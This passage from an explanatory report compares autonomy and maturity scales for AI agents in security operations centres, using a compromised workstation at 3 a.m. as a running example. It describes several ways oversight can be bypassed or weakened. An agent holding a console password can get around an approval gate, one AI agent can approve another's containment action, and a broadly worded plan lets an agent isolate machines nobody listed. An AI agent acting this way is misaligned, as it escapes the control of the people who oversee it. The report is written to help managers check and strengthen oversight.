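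*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), SAE International's report for the standard's tenth anniversary, defends the levels as a shared vocabulary that improved as the field learned and came to give more attention to human roles. The 2026 descriptions fit that account, since several of them now specify what the driver has to do. Kim and colleagues concede that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to produce. These points are fair, but they apply to a vocabulary that specialists have spent twelve years refining, and a SOC scale that borrows only the six names gets none of those refinements.

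### Two attempts to move the ladder into security

*How to Measure Cybersecurity Automation Maturity and Possibility*, from the security vendor Insane Cyber, keeps more of the driving-automation structure than most adaptations. Its six levels combine scope, human intervention and the sophistication of the threats a system can handle. At Level 3, the system handles many situations alone and defers to an analyst when its confidence is low. At Level 4, it works within a defined environment, such as one plant, and does not assume that anyone will intervene. The framework therefore keeps the important distinction between Levels 3 and 4, along with a simple form of operating limits.

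Insane Cyber's scale doesn't specify a fallback response time for the Level 3 analyst or a safe state for Level 4. It also combines three measures into a single number, which doesn't show when they disagree. Its Level 5 requires flawless operation in every environment, which is far stricter than Level 5 for driving. Because the scale measures "maturity", a higher level is better by definition, an interpretation SAE International rejects for its driving levels.

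Trigosec's *What If We Applied the Self-Driving Car Levels to Security?* compares the analyst to the driver, the security tools to the vehicle and the threats to the road. At its Level 2, software may isolate an infected computer, and an analyst then investigates and decides when to reconnect it. At Level 3, software handles a well-defined type of incident from isolation to reconnection and escalates anything unfamiliar. At Level 4, it can respond to threats nobody has seen before. Trigosec separates Levels 3 and 4 by how novel an attack the software can handle, whereas the driving levels separate them by who provides the fallback. A manager therefore can't tell from Trigosec's levels whether anyone has to be on call.

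The two ladders treat the 3 a.m. workstation differently. Insane Cyber lists host isolation at Level 2, where software takes predefined actions under close human supervision, but does not specify whether a person approves the isolation before or after it happens. Trigosec's Levels 2 and 3 both allow isolation without approval, but differ in who completes the response. Both ladders put tools that only raise alerts at Level 1, whereas SAE International does not count warnings as driving automation. Trigosec also places a firewall that automatically blocks known bad addresses at Level 1, although its definition of that level leaves every response to people.

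Trigosec acknowledges some of these limits, including that attackers adapt in ways that weather and traffic do not, that most organizations are at different levels for different functions, and that nobody has settled who is liable when a system wrongly blocks customers. These are good reasons to use its levels to start a discussion rather than to assign duties.

### What force a level has

J3016 does not create legal duties. SAE International describes the levels as technical rather than legal, and use of the standard is voluntary. A feature that does not meet the definition of Level 4 is not "non-compliant" or "unsafe" for that reason. The levels can still influence the law. SAE International notes that some state legislation has defined "autonomous" in a way that roughly matches Level 3 and above, so the line between Levels 2 and 3 can determine which vehicles a statute covers.

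Duties usually need more detail than a level number provides. Kim and colleagues found that policymakers use the levels to explain automation to the public but use specific features and requirements when they write rules. United Nations vehicle regulations, for example, have a named category for driver control assistance systems, which includes hands-off systems that the driver must still supervise.

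Carmakers choose the automation level of their systems, but they also face a growing number of binding rules written by others. *Automated driving global code greenlit* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was approved in June. *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (China Daily, 2026) reported that China released a mandatory national safety standard for these systems in August.

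A SOC autonomy level has much less formal backing than a driving-automation level. Insane Cyber writes that cybersecurity lacks a standardized taxonomy for automation, so it proposed its own. The Australian guidance on AI in cyber defense bases human approval on the impact of an action, not on a numbered level. A vendor can define "Level 3" as it likes. A customer who wants the level to come with obligations has to put them in the contract, including who provides the fallback, how quickly they must respond and which machines the software may isolate.

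## Vendor scales that grade a whole SOC

Some security vendors publish scales that give an entire SOC one level. SentinelOne bases its levels mainly on the technology a SOC uses. SIRP Labs, the company Shuja runs, adds a target for the share of incidents that software resolves without a person. Darktrace reserves its higher levels for a particular type of AI. All three sell the kind of product their upper levels describe.

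### SentinelOne's generations of technology

SentinelOne's scale is a maturity model, which grades how developed an organization's practice is and presents higher levels as better. SentinelOne (2026) was still using it in a June webinar about where most organizations stand and why some stop advancing.

| Level | Technology | Example of what the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual operations | Simple detection rules, each using one source of data | Raises an alert; an analyst investigates and isolates the computer by hand |
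| 1, rules-based operations | Rules that combine several sources; SOAR playbooks | Checks an address against known threats and, if necessary, quarantines the computer |
| 2, AI-assisted operations | Machine-learning detection; an assistant that takes questions in plain language | Searches for unusual logins and ranks the results for an analyst |
| 3, partial autonomy | Language models that write detection rules; AI agents | Opens a ticket or forces a user to log in again |
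| 4, high autonomy | Agents that handle every SOC process | Rolls back infected systems, revoking stolen credentials and updating firewall rules as needed |

In SentinelOne's examples, software has more authority over the 3 a.m. workstation at Level 1 than the AI agent has at Level 3. At Level 1, a playbook can quarantine (isolate) the workstation, taking it offline without asking anyone. At Level 3, the agent opens a ticket for the workstation's owner, and people decide whether to go further with containment.

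The order of SentinelOne's levels makes sense as a history of SOC technology, from fixed rules to machine learning to agents. It also makes sense to give an agent less authority than a playbook, because a SOC can test a playbook's fixed steps before relying on them. But a SOC that reaches Level 3 probably keeps its old playbooks, so a rule written at Level 1 may still take the workstation offline. SentinelOne describes what each level adds but not which older automation keeps running.

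SentinelOne presents Level 4 as hypothetical and suggests it may depend on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Playbooks can already revoke a credential or change a firewall rule, so the hypothetical part is an agent that can judge when to do so with very little supervision.

SentinelOne says in a June 2026 announcement that customers set the degree of autonomy in the product itself, and that the software's verdict on an alert can either trigger an automated response or prompt an analyst with recommended actions. Two SOCs with the same product, both at Level 3, could therefore treat the workstation differently. The manager would learn more from the autonomy setting than from the maturity level.

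### SentinelOne's driving analogy

SentinelOne had earlier tried a six-level scale copied from the driving standard. The company's paper *The Impact of AI in Accelerating Autonomous Security Operations* also adapts some of the standard's terms. It keeps "operational design domain" for the software's operating limits, uses "dynamic security task" for a complete investigation or response, and uses "request to intervene" for a notice that an analyst must start or resume the work. At higher levels, the system relies less on a person to take over.

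At Level 3 of SentinelOne's scale, software handles certain types of threat from investigation to response, but an analyst must be on call to take over when it encounters something unfamiliar. SentinelOne sets no time limit for the analyst to respond. At Level 4, the software manages the whole incident within its operational design domain and recovers from its own malfunctions.

The maturity model has neither the request to intervene nor the operational design domain, and its level numbers have different meanings. On the driving scale, a Level 3 system can contain a familiar attack by itself, while the maturity model's examples for Level 3 go no further than low-risk steps such as tickets. A contract requiring "SentinelOne Level 3" would have to specify which scale.

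The driving article says a Level 5 system would ensure "transparency and accountability without requiring human effort". Software can produce records without human effort, but a person or an organization still has to answer for the damage if the software isolates the wrong server.

The article also warns that people who learn to drive only in self-driving cars would not develop the reactions they need in an emergency, and that new analysts run the same risk. Microsoft's *The Agentic SOC* similarly notes that the repetitive work AI does best is also how junior analysts learn the job, and suggests that they practice checking the AI's decisions under supervision. When a level relies on an analyst as the fallback, the analyst's ability to take over may decline the longer the SOC operates at that level.

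### SIRP's SOC Autonomy Framework

Shuja published the SOC Autonomy Framework in April 2026. It also has six levels, but defines them on four dimensions. Decision scope covers the decisions the software makes without a person initiating them. The autonomous action rate is the share of incidents the software resolves entirely on its own. Governance covers the mechanisms for overseeing it, and the human role is the work left to staff.

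| Level and name | What the software does | What people do | Target action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, Manual SOC | Makes no decisions | Everything | 0% |
| L1, Assisted Detection | Surfaces and ranks alerts | Investigate, decide and respond | 0% |
| L2, Automated Triage | Sorts alerts, adds context, filters out false positives | Validate, investigate and respond | 0–10% |
| L3, Conditional Autonomy | Investigates, recommends and takes low-risk actions | Approve high-impact actions and supervise | 20–50% |
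| L4, High Autonomy | Handles incidents from start to finish within set boundaries | Monitor, handle exceptions and update policy | 70–90% |
| L5, Full Autonomy | Runs the whole SOC lifecycle | Set policy | 99–100% |

Shuja includes L5 for completeness but argues that nobody should aim for it. Moving from L2 to L3 mainly requires more capable software, because at L3 it has to reason about situations that no playbook covers. The move to L4 depends mainly on trust. If the software already investigates well, a SOC could let it act at L4 by changing its permissions in an afternoon, without the evidence and boundaries that Shuja says this step requires.

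### What the autonomous action rate measures

Shuja calculates the rate by dividing the number of incidents that software resolved alone by the total number it took in. An incident counts as resolved alone only if the software completed the detection, investigation, decision, response and documentation without a person approving or changing anything. Many of the percentages vendors advertise use looser criteria. For example, Microsoft reports that agents in its own SOC autonomously investigate 75% of incoming incidents, but an incident would not count as resolved alone under Shuja's definition if a person decided what to do after the investigation.

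The target ranges leave gaps that cover 39 of the 100 percentage points. A SOC where software resolves 60% of incidents is above the range for L3 and below the range for L4. Rates between 10% and 20%, and between 90% and 99%, don't fit a level either. Treating the lower end of each range as a minimum would close the gaps and put the 60% SOC at L3, but Shuja doesn't give a rule for these cases. Shuja describes all the figures as proposals that are based on personal experience and available industry data and still need testing.

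Shuja also proposes that L4 software should escalate fewer than 10% of incidents to people, which is hard to reconcile with the action rate. If the software resolves 70% of incidents alone, the other 30% either involve a person or remain unresolved. If both rates count the same incidents, and an escalation is any incident the software hands to a person, then at least 20% must fall into some other group, such as incidents where an analyst stepped in without being asked. Shuja doesn't define the escalation rate precisely enough to show whether those assumptions hold.

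The rate also counts every incident equally, which is a bigger problem. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 incidents in a month, and 800 of them are trivial, such as duplicate reports and harmless spam. The software closes those 800 by itself. A person works on the other 200 and approves every containment. The action rate is 80%, which is within the range for L4, even though the software can't isolate a workstation without permission.

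Suppose another SOC's software isolates machines without approval in 30 serious incidents, resolves those incidents alone, and passes the other 970 to analysts. Its action rate is 3%, which falls in the L2 range. That is much lower than the first SOC's rate, even though the second SOC has given its software far more authority over company computers.

The result also depends on what counts as an incident. If the first SOC's software discards the 800 trivial reports before anyone records them as incidents, only 200 incidents remain and the rate falls from 80% to zero, even though the software does the same work. Shuja expects L2 products to filter out 50–80% of noise, so the 0–10% target for that level only makes sense if most filtered alerts don't count as resolved incidents. A vendor that quotes an action rate should explain what it counts as an incident.

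A manager who wants to know about containment should ask the narrower question of how many of last month's isolations ran without approval. The first SOC would answer none, and the second at least 30.

### The rule that the lowest dimension sets the level

Shuja assigns a system the lowest level it reaches on any of the four dimensions. The first SOC therefore can't claim L4 based on its 80% action rate, because its analysts still approve high-impact actions, which is a human role at L3.

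The rule works badly when governance is the weak dimension. In Shuja's example, a system with the decision scope of L3 and the governance of L1 is classified as L1. Suppose an agent isolates workstations on its own, but the SOC has no confidence thresholds, written boundaries or usable record of the agent's decisions. The rule puts this agent at L1, "Assisted Detection", the level at which people investigate, decide and respond. A manager who read only the label would think the agent only sorts alerts, when it takes computers offline with very little control.

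Shuja's reason for the rule is that governance "constrains the safe operating envelope", so a system can safely do only as much as its oversight allows. This is a sensible condition for a vendor's claim. It stops a company from advertising L3 merely because its agent can act alone, and gives the company a reason to build the missing controls. But the label then describes how much autonomy the system should have, and a SOC manager also needs to know how much it has now. Reporting all four dimensions would solve the problem. "Decision scope L3, governance L1" clearly warns the manager that the system has more autonomy than its oversight supports, which "L1" alone doesn't show.

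SIRP's own product, OmniSense, raises a related question. Shuja describes it as designed toward L3, with later engineering aimed at L4, and sets out a gate that every autonomous action must pass:

- With high confidence and low impact, the software acts alone.
- With high confidence and high impact, it acts, keeps an audit trail and sends a notification.
- With low confidence, it escalates to a person and includes its reasoning.
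- If the action is out of scope, it refuses.

The second rule doesn't match L3, where high-impact actions need approval. If the agent were confident that an intruder had reached a payment server, and isolating the server was within its scope, the gate would let it isolate the server and then notify someone, which is L4 behavior. A customer would need to check whether the installed product follows the gate or the L3 definition.

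### Darktrace's distinction between types of AI

*Introducing the AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity* (Iddya, 2026) sets out Darktrace's five levels. L0 is manual work, and L1 relies on automation rules. At L2, AI helps with research "but is not trusted to make good decisions". At L3, a SOC trusts specialized AI agent systems with specific tasks and decisions, and at L4 these systems do most of the work independently under high-level oversight.

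Iddya places generative AI agents, including those built on language models, near the bottom of the scale at L2 because people have to check them for errors. At L3, Iddya allows them only for limited uses where mistakes are acceptable. A language-model agent that isolates workstations unattended therefore has no clear level, since it would fit L3 or L4 by its independence but L2 by its technology.

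Measuring how often a particular agent is wrong is a better way for a SOC to judge it than looking at the type of AI it uses, though the concern behind this distinction is reasonable because generative AI makes mistakes. The distinction also isn't very clean. Darktrace's *The AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity* lists language models among the techniques in the company's own product, alongside machine learning that finds patterns without labeled examples. Darktrace sells the specialized kind of system that the maturity model requires at its upper levels.

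Iddya says the model draws on nearly 10,000 deployments of Darktrace's products. That experience is evidence of how the company's customers work, but not of whether specialized agents make fewer mistakes than a rival's generative ones, because it doesn't include a comparison of the two.

Darktrace describes progress separately for risk management, detection and investigation, and incident response, which makes it easier to spot a SOC with advanced investigation but manual containment. One of its measures is triage coverage, which rises from under 25% of alerts to full analysis of every alert. Coverage measures how much triage gets done, but not who decides what happens next. Iddya's account of L3 doesn't settle who decides for the 3 a.m. workstation, since it describes the AI as recommending actions in one place and making some decisions in another.

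### What larger vendors grade

Microsoft's white paper treats technology and authority separately. Its three stages are SOC I, a unified platform; SOC II, generative AI that assists analysts; and SOC III, agents that carry out tasks such as isolating compromised devices. Microsoft stresses that a SOC can work on all three at once, so it does not have to finish SOC II before starting SOC III.

A separate set of tiers covers authority, which the stages do not specify. Agents may add context to alerts on their own, but they need a person's approval to isolate an account, and only a person may make high-risk decisions such as declaring a breach. Microsoft also requires each agent to have a human "agent boss" who directs its work. Microsoft gives isolating a device as an example of SOC III automation but does not place it in a tier, which leaves unclear how much human involvement it requires.

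Palo Alto Networks' *Modernising the SOC* grades software by how fixed its steps are. Its "AI Automation Spectrum" runs from deterministic playbooks, through agentic workflows that combine playbooks with some flexibility, to AI agents that plan and act for themselves. A position on the spectrum doesn't determine whether the software needs approval to act, since a deterministic playbook can isolate a workstation without approval while an AI agent may need it.

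CrowdStrike has graded SOCs on preparation, and Splunk has graded them on adoption. CrowdStrike's *Assess your agentic SOC readiness* offers a self-assessment that assigns a maturity tier based on a SOC's data, automation and use of AI. Splunk published a four-stage model for SOAR in 2022, in which a SOC advances mainly by installing the apps and playbooks listed for each stage. A SOC could install every listed playbook and still require approval for all of them, so a high stage does not necessarily mean high autonomy. Mitra's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, which sets out Splunk's more recent position, has no levels and describes a "Trusted Autonomous SOC" as the goal.

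Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* distinguishes only between "assisted" and "autonomous" experiences. In its autonomous SOC, agents gather evidence and deliver a verdict, but a person still makes the final decision. If that decision includes isolation, a workstation flagged at 3 a.m. would stay connected until someone responded.

### How the authors rate their competitors

Shuja uses the framework to place most of the large vendors' assistants at L1, several smaller vendors at L2, and SIRP's OmniSense at L3 with the qualification "designed toward". Shuja also credits one SIRP rival, Prophet Security, with "aspects of L3". Shuja states that the placements rely on public descriptions, that nobody has independently validated them, and that OmniSense has not achieved verified L3 status.

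D3 Security's *The 12 Best Agentic SOC Platforms in 2026* (2026) uses a scale from AL1 to AL4. At AL2, an agent investigates and recommends, and an analyst approves every action. At AL3, the agent writes the response plan and a person reviews it before anything runs. At AL4, the agent acts alone within policy limits that the customer sets.

| Product | Shuja, April 2026 | D3 Security, November 2026 |
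|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | L1 | AL3, within CrowdStrike's platform |
| SentinelOne Purple AI | L1 | AL3 |
| Microsoft Security Copilot | L1 | AL2, with AL3 agents in preview |
| Prophet Security | Aspects of L3 | AL3 |
| D3 Morpheus | L2 | AL4 |
| SIRP OmniSense | Designed toward L3 | Not among the twelve products |

Differences between the scales and changes to the products between April and November don't fully explain the disagreement. L1 on Shuja's scale means people do all the investigating, while AL3 means the AI investigates and drafts the response, so the two ratings of Charlotte AI are incompatible. CrowdStrike says Charlotte AI analyzes data independently, draws conclusions and takes authorized action within limits set by the security team. That would put it well above L1, although CrowdStrike has an incentive to describe its product favorably.

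Both Shuja and D3 Security call their scales vendor-neutral, and neither places a rival above its own product. This doesn't prove either is wrong, since a company may sincerely believe that certain features matter most, build a product around them, and then write a scale that rewards them. D3 Security, for example, advises buyers to check whether every level runs on one engine, as its own product, Morpheus, does.

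SentinelOne's maturity model is similarly tied to its sales, since the company can sell products for the next level to customers who already use playbooks. It names its own assistant, Purple AI, as an example of Level 2. Techzine's *SentinelOne wants to make the autonomous SOC a reality* (2024) describes the products the company was then promoting under the autonomous SOC label, including a workflow builder and a feature that investigates alerts and recommends a verdict.

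### Agent washing

Shuja's framework is partly a response to agent washing, the relabeling of older products as AI agents. Shuja says Gartner has warned that a large majority of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents lack real agentic capability. D3 Security reports that in June 2026 Gartner placed AI SOC agents at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", the stage of its market chart where enthusiasm most exceeds results.

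In a SOC, the relabeled product might be a playbook with a language model added to write the summary. The summary reads like an analyst's work, but the playbook follows the same steps every time. D3 Security suggests asking whether a playbook's author set the next step in advance or the software chooses it as it works.

A buyer can test whether a product adapts its investigation to the circumstances by giving it two versions of the same alert. In the first, an intruder is using an administrative tool on a workstation. In the second, the change calendar shows that a technician had booked maintenance for 3 a.m., when the tool was used. An agent with access to the calendar should look for different evidence in the second case and may reach a different conclusion. A simple playbook will run the same checks both times unless its author included the calendar.

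Passing this test does not establish an autonomy level. A genuine agent may need approval for every action, while a relabeled playbook may isolate computers without any approval. Agent washing misrepresents how the software works, and a buyer has to check separately what the software may do without approval.

### Checking a claimed level

The best starting point is a log of what the product has done. Microsoft recommends that every agent action create a permanent record of the decision, the data behind it, the agent's confidence and whether a person reviewed it. For approvals, a SOC should also record when each request arrived, who answered it and when. The manager can then count how many isolations ran automatically and how many waited for a person, without relying on the vendor's percentage.

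A log that explains a verdict may not record who authorized the response. SentinelOne says each verdict from Purple AI carries a complete evidence chain, which lets analysts review the steps that led to it. That chain can show why the software judged a workstation to be compromised. To find out why the software was allowed to isolate the workstation, an auditor also needs the policy in force at the time, the permissions of the software's account and any approval.

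D3 Security advises buyers to ask each vendor for the complete audit record of one real incident. It argues that products with several agents produce a separate log for each agent, and someone must piece the logs together. D3 Security sells a single-engine product, so this argument serves its interests, but the request is useful with any vendor. D3 Security also warns that the autonomy level a vendor shows during a sale is often a step or two above that of the generally available product. Buyers should ask which of the demonstrated features are still in preview.

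To see how the product handles situations that past records don't cover, the SOC can run a harmless simulated attack on a spare workstation at 3 a.m. and leave the notification unanswered. If the vendor claims isolation needs approval, the workstation should stay connected. If the vendor claims the product acts alone within limits, the workstation should go offline, but a test server outside those limits should stay connected. The team can repeat the exercise with a missing log source or an incorrect entry in the asset inventory, and try to stop the product partway through.

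The SOC can also use logs to check the agent's confidence, which Shuja's L4 depends on. Suppose the agent reported 95% confidence for each of 200 isolations. If that figure is accurate, about 10 of them should be mistakes. If analysts find 40, the agent was right only 80% of the time, and a rule that lets it act at 95% confidence is allowing four times as many wrong isolations as the SOC expected. Shuja adds that attackers will target these confidence estimates, so good results on ordinary alerts are not enough.

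Independent testing would carry more weight than a vendor's demonstration, and Shuja says a product needs independent measurement before anyone can call it verified L3. But Shuja reports that no comprehensive, vendor-neutral benchmark covers an incident from beginning to end. Existing benchmarks cover narrower tasks. For now, a buyer has to run its own trial or pay an outside assessor to run one, using the buyer's alerts and planned production settings. A model update, a new playbook or wider permissions can make the results out of date.

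Even a careful trial supports giving an agent authority only for the actions it covered. The *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026) from SACR, a security market research firm, recommends giving agents authority for specific response actions, and only when evidence, governance, reliability and verified outcomes support it. If an agent correctly isolated 200 workstations in a trial, the SOC has some reason to trust it with workstations but would need a separate trial before letting it isolate servers.

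## Scales that grade an agent by when a person approves

Some scales grade a single AI agent instead of a whole SOC, and set its level mainly by when a person has to approve its actions. They are meant for business agents in general, but are easy to apply to the 3 a.m. workstation.

### Gartner's four levels

Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026), published in May, sorts agents into four levels and recommends controls for each.

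| Level | What the agent may do | Recommended controls | The 3 a.m. workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, observe | Read defined data sources and report to the user who asked | Limited data access, user login, usage logs, basic testing | Agent summarizes the logs for an analyst |
| 2, advise | Recommend or draft; people carry out every action | Level 1 controls, plus accuracy tests and training in how far to rely on the output | Agent recommends isolation; analyst does it in the console |
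| 3, act with approval | Change systems after a person approves each action | Strong security testing, clear approval steps with an audit trail, a response plan for incidents involving the agent | Agent isolates the machine after the analyst approves |
| 4, act autonomously | Act alone within set limits; people review exceptions, logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, fast rollback, circuit breakers, clear ownership | Agent isolates the machine; analyst reads the log later |

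A circuit breaker halts the agent when it crosses a threshold, such as a sixth isolation in one hour.

Gartner wants controls to vary by level because uniform controls can restrict simple agents too much and autonomous agents too little. If a SOC demands a full security review for an agent that only summarizes logs, the project stalls, and analysts may build their own tool without telling anyone, which Gartner calls "shadow development". But the login and usage log that suffice for the summarizing agent would do little to stop an autonomous agent that starts isolating the wrong computers.

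According to Gartner, failures are most likely when an organization confuses an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access. Gartner's levels only partly separate the two. Levels 1 and 2 are read-only, but Level 4 includes both an agent that can isolate ten spare laptops and one that can isolate every server in the company. A manager has to check each agent's limits to tell them apart.

Gartner also forecasts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in live use. The announcement includes no data or method for the figure. The figure also combines two outcomes, since an enterprise that demotes an agent from Level 4 to Level 3 still uses it. CIO Dive, a trade news site, mentions only decommissioning in its report, which makes the forecast sound more drastic than it is.

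### Reavis's six levels

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Jim Reavis (2026) proposed six levels modeled on the driving standard and suggested who might have to authorize an agent at each one. Reavis is the co-founder and chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance.

| Level | What people do | Who signs off on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Carry out every action themselves | Not specified |
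| 1, assisted | Approve each action | Business owner |
| 2, supervised | Approve a plan or batch of actions | Manager and security team |
| 3, conditional | Set boundaries and handle cases outside them | Formal review board |
| 4, high autonomy | Monitor and step in when something looks wrong | Executive, who accepts the risk in writing |
| 5, full autonomy | Give strategic oversight while the agent sets its own goals | Not suitable for companies today |

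Gartner places approval of each action at Level 3, while Reavis places it at Level 1. If a contract says only "Level 3", Gartner's definition requires an analyst's approval before the agent takes a workstation offline. Under Reavis's definition, the agent does this without approval, provided the action is within the agent's boundaries.

Reavis gives security monitoring with automatic remediation as an example of Level 4. But an agent that isolates workstations unattended could be at Level 3 if written boundaries confine it to that job. Level 4 depends on people noticing strange behavior and reaching a kill switch quickly, which Reavis says may require monitoring around the clock. Level 3 suits a SOC without overnight staff better, because software can enforce the boundaries when nobody is on duty.

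### One approval for a dozen steps

Approval of a plan, at Reavis's Level 2, has no counterpart on Gartner's scale. Suppose the agent finds that the intruder has moved from the first workstation to two more and a file server. It drafts a containment plan with twelve steps:

- isolate the three workstations (steps 1–3)
- reset three employees' passwords (steps 4–6)
- block two outside addresses (steps 7 and 8)
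- delete the phishing message that began the attack from all mailboxes (step 9)
- remove a scheduled task that the intruder left behind (step 10)
- disable a service account, which programs use to log in (step 11)
- isolate the file server (step 12)

If the analyst approves the twelve steps one at a time and spends two minutes on each, the last approval comes after 24 minutes. CrowdStrike reports that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach another system. If the analyst can read the whole plan in eight minutes, one approval lets all twelve steps go ahead at that point, but the first workstation stays connected for eight minutes instead of two. A SOC could avoid this delay by letting the analyst approve the first isolation while the agent drafts the rest of the plan.

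The wording of the plan determines how much the analyst has approved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan-level approval as a single decision over an abstract plan. Suppose the agent discovers a fourth compromised workstation after the analyst approves the plan. The agent has to ask again if the plan listed three machines, but if the plan was to "isolate affected computers", it can continue, and the analyst has authorized the isolation of a machine that nobody had mentioned. Reavis says controls must keep an agent within the approved plan, which is much easier when the plan lists its targets.

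The steps also carry different risks, yet one click approves them all. An analyst can release a workstation in a moment, but disabling the service account might stop the payroll run, and isolating the file server could halt a department's work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a user study of AI agents, let people edit, add, delete and split steps before the agent began. These controls are useful because, as the study notes, a language model's plan can be of high quality and still be wrong. An analyst with the same controls could remove steps 11 and 12 and approve the other ten.

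Another option is to require a second approval. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the code change. A SOC agent could likewise pause for approval before acting on the server or the service account. Reavis recommends that people be able to follow a plan's progress, pause or cancel it, and roll it back to a checkpoint.

### Sign-off, enforcement and open questions

Reavis intends the sign-off rule to make anyone who wants more autonomy argue for it to increasingly senior people. Reviews would also become more frequent, from perhaps once a year at Level 1 to once a week at Level 4. The sign-off records who accepted the risk of unattended isolation, but it covers the whole deployment, so the SOC still has to decide who may approve or reverse a particular isolation at night.

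Reavis argues that software must enforce an agent's limits, because a written policy achieves nothing if the agent can still access systems it is supposed to leave alone. At Level 1, an approval gate would intercept every proposed action and forward only those a person approves. At Level 3, a separate layer would compare each action with machine-readable boundaries, then permit it, block it or send it to a person. This would catch the earlier mistake of giving an agent that may isolate only workstations an account that can also isolate servers. The check works only if every command passes through the gate, so an agent that also holds a password for the endpoint console can bypass it.

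Reavis also considers lowering an agent's level automatically, for example from 3 to 1 during a security incident. That makes sense for an agent that processes invoices, but it would be a bad rule for a SOC agent, which would lose its authority to isolate computers whenever there was an attack to contain. A better trigger would be evidence that an intruder had tampered with the agent or its data.

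Reavis called the scale "an invitation to a conversation rather than a finished proposal" and left several questions open:

- whether three levels would do the job of six
- whether one system should have a single level or different levels for different actions
- how an auditor could verify that a system operates at its claimed level
- whether each industry needs its own version
- how the levels would fit regulations such as the EU AI Act

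### The Alliance's later work

Five days after Reavis's article, the Cloud Security Alliance published a different scale in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), with four levels named after jobs. An Intern agent only observes and reports. A Junior agent recommends actions and needs approval for all of them. A Senior agent carries out permitted types of action and notifies people afterward. A Principal agent runs its own area and escalates unusual cases. The framework lists alert triage as work for an Intern and autonomous incident response as work for a Principal.

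To be promoted, a Junior agent needs at least four weeks at its level, an acceptance rate above 95% for its recommendations, security tests, a clean incident record, and sign-off from its technical owner, its business owner and the security team. A Senior agent needs eight weeks without a critical incident and also approval from a risk committee. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent.

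The acceptance rate is weak evidence that the agent has good judgment. An analyst who approves every isolation without reading the evidence gives the agent a perfect score, and the SOC may then promote it to a level where it acts without prior approval. The same 95% threshold is listed as "accuracy" in the framework's promotion table, but the two measures agree only if the analysts' decisions are correct. A SOC could check those decisions by having a second analyst investigate a sample of the approved isolations.

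The Cloud Security Alliance has since built on these four levels. In April, Reavis (2026) named the Agentic Trust Framework as one of two "flagship specifications" in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*. In June, the Alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) for open peer review, setting out how to integrate the framework into its wider plan for governing agents. Reavis's six-level scale, which the April paper didn't mention, appears to have remained a proposal.

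### Levels named by the user's role

Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, name their five levels after the user's role:

- **Operator (L1).** The analyst runs the investigation, and the agent helps on request, for instance by suggesting a log query.
- **Collaborator (L2).** They share the work. The agent checks other computers while the analyst phones the technician, and the analyst can take over the agent's part at any time.
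- **Consultant (L3).** The agent leads and asks for information or advice, such as whether the technician had unscheduled work that night.
- **Approver (L4).** The agent settles on isolation and asks only for a yes or no. It otherwise contacts the analyst only when it can't continue alone, for example because it lacks a password.
- **Observer (L5).** The agent isolates the workstation. The analyst can read its activity log, and has no control except an emergency switch that stops everything the agent is doing.

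On Feng and colleagues' scale, a consultant can tell the agent something that changes its conclusion, while an approver responds to a conclusion the agent has already reached. This is why they put approval near the top. An agent that investigates alone and waits for approval before isolating a workstation is at Level 4 on their scale, Level 3 on Gartner's, Level 2 in the Agentic Trust Framework and Level 1 on Reavis's.

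The observer level, where a person can intervene only with an emergency switch, does not describe most unattended response in a SOC. Analysts usually want to release one workstation or correct one mistake while the agent keeps working. Using the switch to stop a mistaken isolation would also stop the agent from containing a real attack elsewhere.

Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A triage agent could ask a response agent to contain the workstation and then, as the user, approve the isolation without any person agreeing to it.

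*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied these levels to 30 general-purpose products, using public information and developers' replies. Most products covered a range of levels, and business platforms had a particularly wide gap between setup and use. People configured the agents at L1 or L2, but on six of the 13 platforms the finished agents often ran at L3 to L5, started by an event such as a new email, with nobody involved during the task. A SOC agent that starts when an alert fires could have the same gap, so a manager who sees approvals during setup should check that they still apply when the agent is in use.

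Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body verify an agent's level and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. To find the level, testers would first run the agent without help and rate it L5 if it reached a set success rate. Otherwise, they would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it reached that rate.

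This test partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and an agent isolates computers without asking anyone but is right only 60% of the time, so it fails the first round. If an analyst's advice then raises its score above 90%, the agent gets L3, even though it acts alone in normal use. A certificate for a SOC agent should therefore also record what the agent does when nobody responds.

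### The stakes and the approver

A SOC manager can tell from an approval-based level when a person has to act, which most maturity models don't show. At SentinelOne's Level 3, whether a workstation goes offline depends on which playbooks the SOC has kept. At Gartner's Level 3, the agent must leave the workstation connected if nobody answers its request for approval.

Approval-based levels, like the ten-step scale and the driving levels, don't account for how easy an action is to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* treats this as a property of the action itself. Reavis recognizes the problem and suggests a matrix that would set controls by both autonomy and the type of action. Reavis also asks whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over actions that could cause irreversible harm.

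The level also does not show whether the approver can judge the request. An analyst who has spent ten minutes on the evidence and a manager who taps "Approve" on a phone after being woken up both count as human approval. Gartner warns that approvals can degrade under time pressure or fatigue and create "a false sense of safety", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approving actions one by one is already showing strain.

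## A research model that computes autonomy from risk and trust

Mohsin and colleagues try to account for risk, which approval-based levels leave out. Their framework calculates the autonomy of a SOC task from its complexity, its risk and analysts' trust in the software, and matches the result to one of the five levels they adapted from the driving standard.

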